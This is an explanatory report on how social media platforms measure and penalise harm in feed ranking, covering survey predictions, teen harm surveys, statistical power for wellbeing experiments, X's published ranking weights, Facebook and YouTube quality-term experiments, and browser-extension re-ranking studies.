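One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual survey answers at about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The predictions therefore account for about 4% of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation). If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the model will rank two random posts in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the same assumption, a filter that removed the 10% of posts with the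 worst predictions would catch only about 17% of the posts that users would rate in the worst 10%.

Such a weak prediction can still be useful over many posts. On the same assumptions, the tenth of posts with the highest predictions would get answers averaging 0.35 SD above the mean. The figure of 0.2 also understates how well the model predicts people's opinions, since each answer includes some random variation that no model could predict. Several platforms found that the same model worked better for some users and subjects than for others, and gave cats and politics as an example. A correlation measured over the whole feed may therefore not show how well the model works on the posts most likely to do harm.

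Answers also depend on wording. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post makes "you" angry and whether it would make "people" angry, and between asking whether someone likes a post and whether it is good for the world. Surveys of teenagers show a similar gap. In 2024, 48% of American teens said that social media has a mostly negative effect on people their age, according to Pew Research Center's *Meta and TikTok settle child safety lawsuits*. Pew Research Center (2026) compared teens' experiences of TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, and most said that their own use had neither helped nor hurt their mental health, according to PetaPixel's *Teenagers in the US Say Social Media Isn't Particularly Harming Them* (2026). The two surveys also differ in other ways, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

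The answer scale also affects what a survey can measure. Several participants said that people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is already an easy standard to meet. YouTube has used a scale on which four of the five options are favourable, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding". This scale separates good videos from excellent ones, but it groups dull videos with dangerous ones under "not good".

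Survey questions about whether a post is good or bad for the world can capture harms to people other than the user answering. An internal Facebook analysis in 2020 found that users rated posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, "bad for the world" more often than average and "good for the world" less often. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose this question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. If so, agreement between the survey and those measures is not independent evidence that either is right.

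Like any immediate judgement, an answer given seconds after a video misses harm that builds up over a week of viewing.

### Asking about bad experiences

Some surveys ask users what has happened to them instead of showing them a post to judge. Meta's version, the "tracking reach of integrity problems survey" (TRIPS), ran on Facebook and Instagram. It estimated the share of users who had encountered problems such as bullying and harassment, nudity, misinformation and impersonation in the previous seven days. Users could report harassment in TRIPS even if it happened in private messages or used words that no classifier recognised. *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* recounts that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, made this argument for surveys to the US Senate.

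TRIPS could also detect changes that a count of incidents would miss. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram users who had recent product changes reported bullying that was less severe, but no less common, than in a holdout group without those changes.

A TRIPS answer covers a week in which the user may have seen a thousand posts, and it doesn't identify the ones responsible. Engineers could train a model to predict who will report bullying in the survey, but they would still have to work out what those people had seen to lower the right posts in the ranking. Such surveys are therefore best suited to comparisons with a holdout group. The answers also depend on users' memory and on whether a teenager calls a cruel joke bullying.

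The Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023) asks similar questions from outside the companies. The centre, at the University of Southern California, follows a nationally representative panel, with a sample of 1,965. For each platform, it measures how many users had an experience that affected them negatively, saw content they considered bad for the world, learned something useful or felt connected to others. It ran the first wave from March to May 2023 and asked about a 28-day period.

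The sample is large enough to compare popular platforms but too small to detect modest changes. If 30% of the panel use a platform and 10% of those users report a bad experience, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points. Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* reports that bad experiences mostly held steady up to January 2025, but a fall from 10% to 9% on one platform could easily have gone unnoticed.

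In a 2026 study in *JAMA Pediatrics*, researchers from Stanford, New York University and USC analysed answers to such questions from 472 Americans aged 13 to 17. The study covered 20 platforms, from Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to email and text messages. *Risks faced by teens online vary by platform, study shows* (Medzerian, 2026) presents the results through an interview with two of the researchers, who distinguish three categories: harm caused by contact, harm caused by content, and regretted or excessive use. Unwanted contact and sexual advances were most common on Snapchat. Instagram tended to have more unwanted sexual images, violent or disturbing images, and content that made teens feel worse about themselves. TikTok disrupted sleep the most.

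The study also covered life offline, and found that more teens had experienced bullying in person than on any one platform. Violent and unwanted sexual images were more common online. Dolan (2026), in *Negative feelings about life are more common among teens on Instagram and TikTok*, describes bullying as about equally common online and in person. Both statements can be true if online bullying happens on several platforms. A platform that measured bullying only on its own service could not tell whether a fall there meant that bullying had decreased or had moved elsewhere.

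With 472 respondents, only large differences between platforms are reliable. If 250 of the teens used a platform and 10% of them reported some experience, the margin of error would be almost 4 points either way. The comparison also cannot show that ranking caused the harm. Snapchat's high rate of unwanted contact could come more from messaging than from a feed. TikTok may disrupt more sleep partly because teens use it more. In Pew's 2025 survey, 21% used it "almost constantly", compared with 12% for Instagram.

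*What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* (Haidt, Hancock and Lim, 2026) describes plans to turn the study into a regular, independent survey. Its questions build on an internal Meta survey of teens' bad experiences that Béjar disclosed in 2023. Jonathan Haidt considers social media one of the two main causes of the teen mental health crisis, while Jeff Hancock thinks it is one of many contributing factors and also has benefits. They agree that the public lacks reliable data for comparing platforms.

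They draw an analogy with cars, where systematic collision data showed that car design caused some injuries. A rigid steering column, for example, could be driven into the driver's chest. Their survey would measure the rate of harm on each platform, much like injury rates for each make of car. That might push companies to compete on safety, but identifying which part of a platform causes the harm still requires data from inside the platform or an experiment that changes one part of it.

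### Signs of compulsive use

A platform already logs the time of every session, so it can look for compulsive use without surveying users. Engineers could count sessions that run past midnight, or how often someone reopens an app within a minute of closing it. A model can use these records to predict early in an evening whether a session is likely to run late. The prediction is more about a session or a person than a post, and the last video a user watches before falling asleep may have had little to do with keeping her up. The prediction is therefore more useful for setting a session-level reward or deciding when to suggest a break than for scoring individual items.

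*Toward defining problematic media usage patterns in adolescents* (JAMA, 2025) proposes classifying problematic patterns of use without considering content. Such a pattern should at least prompt further evaluation, which is a lower standard than a ranking penalty would need. A nurse who watches videos at 3 a.m. after a late shift has the same log as a student who is ruining her sleep. A third person with the same log may have opened the app because she was already awake, so her sleeplessness caused the session.

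Total time is an even rougher measure. Brown (2026), writing in *Reason*, describes a very large study of schoolchildren from fourth to twelfth grade in which moderate users of social media had better wellbeing than both heavy users and non-users. If moderate use caused this difference, a penalty on every minute would discourage beneficial use as well as harmful use. But the study found only an association, and children who do well may simply be more likely to use social media moderately.

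Asking about regret separates some cases that look the same in the logs. Two people may each spend 90 minutes on an app, one watching a concert she had looked forward to and the other unable to stop scrolling. But regret also reflects what people think they ought to say. In Pew's 2024 survey, 45% of teens said they spent too much time on social media, which is too large a share to identify the users in real difficulty. A platform could ask more specific questions, such as whether last night's session lasted longer than the user had intended. But as with other surveys, the data would be sparse, making it hard to collect enough answers to train a predictive model, and the answers would depend on how the questions were worded.

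### General wellbeing and the size of an experiment

The broadest measures are questionnaires on mood, life satisfaction, or symptoms of depression and anxiety. They come closest to what people usually mean by wellbeing, but they are almost useless for scoring individual posts. If someone sees 200 posts a day and fills in a questionnaire once a month, the platform has one response for 6,000 posts, and that response also reflects everything else that happened to her that month. The platform can, however, compare the average answers of users with and without a change to the recommender.

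According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing and polarization by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. For someone in the middle of the distribution, 0.05 SD means moving from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups to detect a difference of d standard deviations is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

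The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which limits how often an experiment will show a difference when there is none. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

Asking the same questions before the experiment reduces the required sample size. If answers before and after have a correlation of r, researchers can subtract the part of each later answer that the earlier one predicts, which multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r². The last column below uses r = 0.7.

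| Difference to detect | People per group | With baseline answers (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 200 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 3,200 |
| 0.027 SD | 21,500 | 11,000 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 80,000 |

These figures count people who answer the questionnaire, and many of those who start an experiment drop out. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranking algorithms with a browser extension. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week. One-seventh of users were assigned to each algorithm and two-sevenths to the control group, which leaves about 1,340 people per algorithm and 2,680 controls. Comparing one algorithm with the control group would have 80% power only for differences of at least about 0.09 SD. Combining all five algorithms lowers this minimum to 0.064 SD, and adjusting for baseline answers that correlate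 at 0.7 with the final answers would lower it further to about 0.046 SD.

A large platform can recruit far more people. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change, comparing users who had the change with a group held out from it for six months, and found no difference in general wellbeing. If the two groups were the same size, the survey had 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.018 standard deviations. This is good evidence that the change had little effect on those users' average wellbeing over six months.

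### Why narrow measures respond when broad ones do not

Some survey answers depend directly on the ranking. If engineers increase the penalty on nudity, people see less of it, and fewer of them say in surveys that they have seen any. Any effect on their life satisfaction comes through several further steps and gets smaller at each one.

Suppose 10% of users receive unwanted sexual messages in a given week and a change reduces this to 8%. An experiment with about 3,200 people per group would have 80% power to detect the drop. If receiving such messages lowers a person's wellbeing by 0.3 SD, sparing 2% of users raises average wellbeing by 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 SD. Detecting that would take about 436,000 people per group. The benefit to those 2% is the same in both calculations, but the wellbeing average also includes the 98% of users for whom nothing changed.

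Instagram saw this pattern when it tested hiding like counts. Reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general wellbeing did not change measurably. One platform at the workshop summarised its experience as "a narrow scope works". Reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teens is possible, but raising teens' general wellbeing is quite difficult. Even satisfaction with the platform seldom changes enough for an experiment to detect. Another participant suggested asking users about their last session, as a compromise between asking about one post and asking about their lives.

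Much larger changes do have measurable effects on broad scales. An essay in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, which argues that social media harms teenagers, cites a 2026 meta-analysis by Lopes and colleagues of 35 studies with 7,160 participants. Among people of college age, taking at least a week off social media or cutting down on it reduced symptoms of depression by 0.21 SD and anxiety by 0.27 SD. Participants knew that they had cut down, and some may have expected to feel better, which may explain part of the effect.

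A ranking change with a tenth of that effect would shift depression scores by 0.021 SD. Detecting it would take about 36,000 people per group, compared with about 360 for the full effect. Most ranking changes replace some posts with others while people keep using the same app, so small results from ranking experiments are compatible with a substantial effect of social media as a whole.

### What a null result on wellbeing leaves open

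A null result from a small experiment may mean only that it had too few people. Even a large experiment can miss harm to a minority, because the average barely changes. If 2% of users lose a full standard deviation of wellbeing and nobody else is affected, the average falls by 0.02 SD, and an experiment needs about 39,000 people per group to detect it. On a platform with 100 million users, that 2% is two million people. If researchers could identify them in advance, an experiment on them alone would need only 16 per group. Facebook's survey of 100,000 people would probably have missed the same loss among 1% of users.

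In an average, gains for some users can also cancel out losses for others. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers embrace complexity in social media and teen mental health* describes a study in which heavier use went with generally worse psychological outcomes for most adolescents, but with a mix of better and worse ones for a significant minority. Cunningham and colleagues note that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. Workshop participants disagreed about how common such differences between users are. Several platforms often found them between countries, age groups and levels of use, while others found that most ranking changes affected all groups in about the same proportion.

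Many experiments also end before slow harms appear. Many publishers say they respond to changes in ranking, and users in a holdout group still read posts written for the main feed, so comparing the groups misses any harm that these posts cause in both. A wellbeing survey of users does not cover people who are harassed on a platform they have never joined.

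## What platforms found when they added quality and harm terms

Several large platforms already subtract some measure of harm or low quality when they rank posts. Published code shows which measures a company uses and how heavily it weights them, but only an experiment can show how those weights affect people's feeds or how long people stay. Most public results come from leaked Facebook documents or short remarks by employees, so the figures are often more precise than the descriptions of how the companies obtained them.

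### Negative weights in X's ranking code

Twitter published its ranking formula in March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that no major social media platform had done this before. The formula heavily weighted the predicted probability of negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested in this tweet", so users could improve their feeds by spending a little time rejecting posts. It did not appear to include predictions of passive behaviour, such as pausing over a tweet. Narayanan welcomed that too, because ranking by such behaviour promotes trashy posts that people stare at but would never share.

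The positive weights strongly favoured conversation. A reply counted the same as 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, and a reply that the tweet's author answered counted the same as 75 retweets. Twitter kept the weights in a separate file so that staff could adjust them often, and it had changed the file once by the time Narayanan wrote.

PPC Land reported that X released a new system in January 2026 that predicted 15 actions, including blocks, mutes and reports. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August release. Social Media Today lists the weights on four negative actions. The last column below shows how likely each action must be to cancel out a 5% chance of a like.

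| Predicted action | Weight | Probability that cancels a 5% chance of a like |
|---|---|---|
| Report | −234 | 1 in 9,400 |
| Mute | −59 | 1 in 2,400 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Block | −31 | 1 in 1,200 |

Blocking someone is more drastic than muting them, yet a block has about half the weight of a mute. The weights partly compensate for how rarely people take each action, so they are a poor guide to how much harm X attributes to each one.

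A post that makes people angry can still gain from this formula. Suppose a viewer has a 3% chance of replying to an insulting post, a 0.05% chance of tapping "not interested" and a 0.005% chance of reporting it. At the August weight of 5, the predicted reply adds 0.150, and the two negative predictions subtract 0.033. The viewer would have to be more than six times as likely to tap "not interested" to cancel the gain.

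Audits of real feeds are consistent with this. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with these users' reported values, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to an out-group, compared with a chronological feed. Neither audit tested the same algorithm without its negative weights, so the amplification might have been worse without them.

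When a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, the August code maps its score to a narrow band just above zero, so the post ranks below every post with a non-negative total. Doubling the negative weights would move more posts into this band but would only reorder the posts already there.

The 2026 formula also includes the passive behaviour that Narayanan was glad to see left out. Each predicted second of looking at a post adds 0.004 to the post's score, so 30 seconds adds 0.12, as much as a 24% chance of a like. A disturbing image that holds people's attention could gain more this way than it loses from the small chance that they report it.

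X's filters, which are separate from the score, are more lenient towards accounts the viewer follows. Following an author removes 26 of the checks that can hide a post, including a spam classifier tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even if that causes more false alarms. A false alarm does less damage when it hides a stranger's post than when it hides one the viewer asked to receive. But X therefore applies its strictest filtering only to recommended posts, and viewers get less protection from abusive accounts they follow.

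X keeps changing the weights. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in a later release. He presents the latest change as a higher penalty for posts that people reject. But the weight on a like had also risen since August, from 0.5 to 0.708, so "not interested" fell from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like. It rose relative to the weight on copying a post's link, which stayed at 20. Only relative weights affect the order of a feed, so raising a harm weight can have little effect if other weights rise too.

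The code alone is also not enough to explain why a system recommended a particular post. In 2023 Twitter withheld its trained models and the data behind them, which Narayanan thought was unavoidable for privacy reasons. In May 2026 X released a small trained version of its ranking model that outsiders can run. Experts quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* still considered the code's publication not very meaningful, because it was unclear what data the system relied on. To measure the effect of the negative weights, X would have to compare feeds with and without them.

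### Removing credit for engagement

Facebook has used another method for political posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2021 it stopped counting predicted comments and shares when ranking these posts. Two other platforms at their workshop also used modified ranking formulas for political and health content.

Suppose a post about an election has a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, and a holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. Under X's August weights, the election post scores 0.125 and the photo 0.075. Without credit for replies, the election post scores 0.025 and drops below the photo, which scores 0.05.

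This method needs a classifier that recognises political posts, but not an estimate of how harmful each one is. A notice about where to vote loses its credit for engagement along with a rumour about stolen ballots, although the notice probably had less of it. The method also can't lower a post's score by more than engagement had raised it, so a hateful post that people read but don't comment on or share keeps almost the same score.

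Facebook has also removed the weight on angry reactions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of Mexican front-page news on Facebook in which a rise of two standard deviations in angry reactions was associated with 21% more reshares, the largest increase of the four reactions studied. If the ranking formula rewards both angry reactions and reshares, a post that angers people can gain from both. The study found a correlation, so it doesn't show how much resharing would fall if the feed gave angry reactions no weight.

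X may now do something similar with posts that fish for engagement. Mick describes labels for posts that appear to push people to reply, share or click, and quotes X's explanation that it does not count predicted replies when ranking a post with the reply label. He could not confirm that X had switched on the last part of this system. If the system works as described, people who write posts to suit the formula would get no credit for replies they draw by asking everyone to comment "yes".

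### Training a model on what users reject

These changes all affect the weights applied to a model's predictions. Yueqi Wang and colleagues at Google changed the training itself in a 2023 conference paper, *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (cited in *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns*, 2025). A sequential recommender predicts what a user will choose next from the order of her past actions, and it is normally trained to give a high probability to the items she went on to choose. The Google researchers added a loss for items she disliked, so that the model also learns to avoid recommending them.

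In a simple version of this idea, p is the probability the model assigns to an item. The loss is −log p if the user chooses the item and −λ log(1 − p) if she dislikes it. The first loss falls as p increases, and the second falls as p decreases.

The two losses can have very different strengths. Models of this kind usually score every item and use a formula called softmax to convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each training step then raises a chosen item's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers a disliked item's score in proportion to λp. If p is 0.001, a choice pushes the score up by 0.999 units and a dislike pushes it down by 0.001λ. At λ = 1, the dislike therefore has about a thousandth of the effect, and the two effects are equal when p is 0.5.

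When a service has millions of items, the model gives most of them tiny probabilities. This kind of loss therefore acts mainly on items the model was already likely to recommend, which are also the ones a user is most likely to see again. Designers may need a large λ for a single dislike to have a noticeable effect. The effect also spreads to similar items, because the model represents them by similar numbers and can't easily lower one item's score without lowering the others.

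Such a loss can change which items the ranking stage receives. A candidate model trained on dislikes may stop proposing the kinds of video that users dislike. If engineers instead subtract predicted dislikes in the value function, the candidate model may keep proposing those videos, and the ranking model has to demote them every time. Training the candidate model on dislikes is the closest industry work comes to training a recommender to avoid harm, although a dislike can mean anything from boredom to distress.

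In the title of the Google paper, "responsiveness" refers to how recommendations change after a user rejects something. This is hard to judge from ordinary logs because feeds change from day to day anyway, and people who dislike one cooking video often keep watching others. A cleaner test gives the model two histories that are identical except that the user disliked a particular item in one of them. Any difference in the recommendations then comes from the dislike. A model could do very well on this test and still recommend harmful posts that nobody rejects.

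In *Recommendations with Negative Feedback via Pairwise Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues worked with the Chinese online retailer JD.com on a recommender that uses reinforcement learning to learn from both positive and negative feedback. They had far more negative feedback than positive, and worried that it would outweigh the positive. Facebook had the opposite problem, because negative reactions there are rare.

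The difference probably comes from what counts as negative. Shoppers pass over many products for each one they click, but Facebook users have to take a deliberate action to dismiss a post. If a shopper ignored 20 products for every click, and the reward was −1 for each ignored product and +1 for each click, the policy would learn mostly from products that nobody had objected to. A harm term built from ignored items would teach the policy to show things people want, which an engagement objective already does.

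### What changed in people's feeds

Experiments show whether such terms reach the posts that users see. The table gives the main results in the review by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Change | When measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms for a random group | 1 month | Impressions up by about 0.4% |
| | 2 years | Lower overall activity |
| YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | 3 weeks | Watch time down by 0.5% |
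| | 3 months | Watch time above the holdout group's |
| Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts (2020) | 15 days | Views of misinformation down by 12% |
| Facebook added predicted dislikes (reported in 2022) | Not reported | "Viral inflammatory content" down by 8–10% |
| Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions" (2018) | 6 months | No difference in general wellbeing |

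The "worth your time" test is useful because Facebook measured an outcome that was not in the formula. People saw less misinformation, even though the model predicted only whether they would consider a post worth their time, not whether it was true. A fall in posts that people were predicted to rate poorly would have shown only that the formula worked as written.

The choice of question may explain part of this result. Several platforms told the workshop that they had tried different wordings to find questions whose answers matched their existing quality measures. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can use an innocuous question to justify a more controversial demotion. The test also covered only political posts and lasted 15 days, which is too short to learn much about retention.

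Facebook trained its dislike model on taps on the small X in the corner of each post. Few people tap the X, but there were enough taps to train the model. Adding it to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3%, answers that a post "helps to understand political issues" by 3.9%, and answers that it "leads to useful political discussions" by 4.3%. These answers are separate from the taps, so the model seems to have learned something more general than which posts people want to dismiss.

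Facebook also combined negative reactions from varied groups of people to find accounts that posted low-quality content. When people were asked whether posts were high quality, this improved their answers by more than 2%. Requiring negative reactions from varied groups makes it harder for one political faction to suppress an opponent's account. Some platforms deal with organised reporting by limiting how much such signals count, or by giving each user a trust score.

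None of these changes removed most of the harmful material. Views of misinformation fell by 12%, and views of inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. The published results do not include the weights Facebook used, so they can't show whether a heavier weight would have removed much more or whether the predictions were too weak for it to make much difference.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute found the use of item-level surveys in content recommendation "far from pervasive", although five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used them in their systems. YouTube has used them for years. In 2019, its engineers described how a neural network predicts survey answers, and how YouTube ranks videos by these predictions and other "satisfaction objectives" as well as by engagement.

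Despite its name, the "meaningful social interactions" metric that Facebook adopted in 2018 is a measure of engagement. The company changed which kinds of engagement it favoured, but did not subtract any measure of harm. Its survey of 100,000 people found no effect on wellbeing, but this does not show what a penalty on harm would do.

Even answers about Facebook itself barely changed. The number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5%. If one user in five had chosen that rating before, this would mean one more person in every thousand. A 2019 document reported at best barely significant effects on satisfaction with the feed and its relevance. Another document, from 2020, called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions."

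### Effects over weeks and years

In the two experiments that followed retention or activity for longer, the feed with more quality control had lower engagement at first and did better later. When Facebook removed quality terms for some users, their activity rose at first, then fell below that of other users. When YouTube added a demotion, watch time fell at first, then recovered.

Demoting low-quality posts causes an early loss because it replaces posts that people click with posts they click less. In 2019 Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality by its internal scoring system. The later gain must come from people who would otherwise have used the service less or left, and it takes time for there to be enough of them to make a difference.

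A very small rise in churn would be enough to cancel a short-term gain in activity. If removing the quality terms raised activity by 0.4% immediately but also raised monthly churn from 2% to 2.017%, the extra departures would cancel the gain after about two years. At the significance and power used in the earlier sample-size calculations, a one-month test would need about 11 million people in each group to detect this change in churn. A two-year comparison of how many people remained would need about 600,000 per group, because the small monthly differences add up.

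Short launch tests can miss long-term effects. A team that judged YouTube's demotion by watch time over one or two weeks would probably have rejected it, and a team might have approved removing Facebook's quality terms after a one-month test. Internal documents describe Facebook's question about whether posts are good for the world as support for models that would demote unwanted content. If such a demotion made people open the app slightly less often in a short test, staff would have a reason to choose a weaker version, even if the stronger one would have kept more users over two years.

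Both long-term results have limits as evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz for Facebook's two-year result, and give only the direction of the change. YouTube's figures come from one of its executives, Cristos Goodrow, in a book by the investor John Doerr. Neither result comes with a margin of error. The Facebook experiment also removed several terms together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to retention.

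The terms against clickbait and "adsfarm" pages contributed most to Facebook's early gain, and YouTube's demotion also targeted sensational videos. People tend to discover soon after a click that such content is worthless, and they can easily blame the platform. This suggests that b, the effect of harm on leaving in the earlier retention formula, is positive for this kind of content. It does not show that b is positive for bullying, lost sleep or videos about self-harm.

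Ranking by predicted engagement also seems to help retention. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed. The time they spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. Twitter had kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others. Many large platforms have kept such groups for months or years, and these users used the service less throughout. A company that removed either engagement predictions or quality terms would therefore probably lose users.

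The chronological feeds also show why removing a whole ranking system is a poor test of its harm terms. On Twitter, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher for the group with the chronological feed than for other users, because the ranked feed included measures meant to reduce such posts. If this rate is a share of all posts seen, the chronological group still saw about a third fewer abusive posts in total, because it saw far fewer posts. In that case, whether the ranked feed did less harm depends on whether abusive posts are counted per hundred posts seen or per day.

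YouTube had a similar experience earlier, in 2012, when it stopped ranking videos by clicks alone and began to maximise a combination of clicks and watch time. It reported that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. Clicks and watch time are both measures of engagement, and YouTube added no separate measure of harm. But watch time helps to distinguish good videos from those with misleading thumbnails, so including it can have some of the effect of a penalty on clickbait.

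Finding the weights that maximise retention is much harder than showing that one change helped. A company would need many large, long experiments to compare even a modest number of combinations of weights. Past data covers more combinations but can mislead. For example, people who report posts may be the most committed users, so a company could wrongly conclude that making people want to report posts keeps them on the platform.

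Surveys may help with retention, though there is less evidence for this than for quality terms. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models of item-level survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Other models did not. The result depended on how the company worded the question and whether it measured retention by views or visits. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this link, but they still consider wider use of these surveys, along with better measures of quality, the most promising near-term step.

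### Harms that the comparisons miss

A platform can keep a quality term for reasons unrelated to retention, such as pleasing advertisers, regulators, app stores or its own staff, so its use of the term is no evidence that the term raises retention. People who have worked in and studied large platforms argue in Lawfare that a company that wants to last must look after the health of its service as well as engagement. The two long experiments support this for clickbait, but not for harms that never reduce use, because a retention experiment cannot detect them.

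The experiments also don't measure how publishers would respond if a change applied to everyone. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. They mostly reposted material that had already attracted high engagement. If Facebook had removed its quality terms for all users, such publishers would have had more to gain from this tactic, and the feed could have become worse than the one the experimental group saw.

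The quality terms had not solved that problem. Between 60% and 80% of the posts in the most-viewed lists that Facebook published in 2021 and 2022 failed at least one basic check, for example because the account was anonymous or had copied the post.

Companies also choose what to publish, and leaks include only the documents someone copied, so a failed harm term may have left no public record. The workshop offers a partial check, because participants could compare results from several firms. One of the paper's authors told Tech Policy Press that many companies had made the same findings as Facebook, and called those findings the "basic physics of social media". Outsiders can't examine most of the underlying data.

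The way companies usually divide users in experiments also makes it hard to measure how a harm term changes what the system learns. If both groups share the same prediction models, those models learn from everyone's behaviour. Suppose 1% of users get a feed without a harm term. Their clicks make up only about 1% of the new training data, so the models continue to learn mainly from feeds that have the term. The experiment then measures the immediate effect of the formula and how users react to it, but largely misses the effect of retraining the models on data from feeds without the term. To include that effect, a platform would have to train separate models on each group's data alone, and make both groups large enough for the models to be equally good.

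## Independent experiments on live feeds

Outside researchers cannot edit a platform's value function, but they can change what its users see. Volunteers install a browser extension (a small program that alters web pages) that re-orders their feed whenever they open it. The researchers compare these volunteers with others whose feed stayed the same. This lets the researchers measure outcomes that a company might not study or publish, such as how people feel about supporters of the other political party.

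### Re-ranking a feed in the browser

*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains how the method works. When someone opens X, the page requests posts from X's servers and receives about 35 at a time. A browser extension intercepts each batch before it appears and usually sends the text to the researchers' own server, where a classifier or language model scores the posts. The server returns them in a new order, and the user sees what looks like a normal feed. The extension can also hide posts, insert new posts or survey questions, and record what the user views and likes.

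Scoring posts slows the feed, and the delay might put people off regardless of what the feed contains. Researchers therefore send the control group's posts through the same process and return them unchanged. In one experiment on X, the feed took about three seconds longer to load at first, and only 24 of 1,256 participants mentioned the delay afterwards.

An extension can normally re-order only the posts that the platform has already sent, because the rest of what the platform could show stays on its servers. If 30 of the 50 posts in a batch are hostile, someone who reads 30 posts will see at least 10 hostile ones, whatever the order. Demoting posts is easier than promoting them, because a batch chosen for engagement may contain few posts worth promoting. Some researchers get around this by collecting posts from public accounts or from other participants' feeds.

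The method also fails on phones, because the official apps block it. A participant who does 60% of her scrolling on a phone sees the altered feed for at most the other 40%. If effects grow in proportion to exposure, the experiment will measure at most 40% of the effect that a platform-wide change would have on her. Her friends also keep their old feeds, and the people who write posts have no reason to write differently.

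Meanwhile, the platform keeps ranking posts by its own value function and learning from what participants do. A participant who sees fewer hostile posts will like fewer of them, and the platform may then send her fewer. Piccardi and colleagues warn that this feedback can strengthen an intervention and make its results harder to interpret.

### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the largest of the extension experiments discussed here. Stray and colleagues changed volunteers' feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time, from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the US presidential election. They screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment to get a final sample of 9,386. All participants had reported doing at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

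Three of the five algorithms came from a competition among researchers, and the team chose the other two. Those two promote "bridging" content, posts and comments that might help people understand those they disagree with. Uprank Bridging ranks content by six qualities, including compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic uses the same six but subtracts scores for insults, threats, moral outrage and similar content.

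The competition entries added posts from elsewhere. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict partisan stereotypes, such as one about Texas producing more solar energy than California. Diverse Approval replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would value. Add News inserted stories from 95 news organisations, which made up at most 15% of the feed.

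The main outcome was affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and about the other one. Participants rated both parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and said how comfortable they would be having friends from each. The experience index used four questions from the Neely Center's survey. For wellbeing, participants said how often in the past two weeks they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives.

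The table shows changes relative to the control group. A dagger marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Wellbeing (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
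| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | +0.013 | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.016 | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.003 | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

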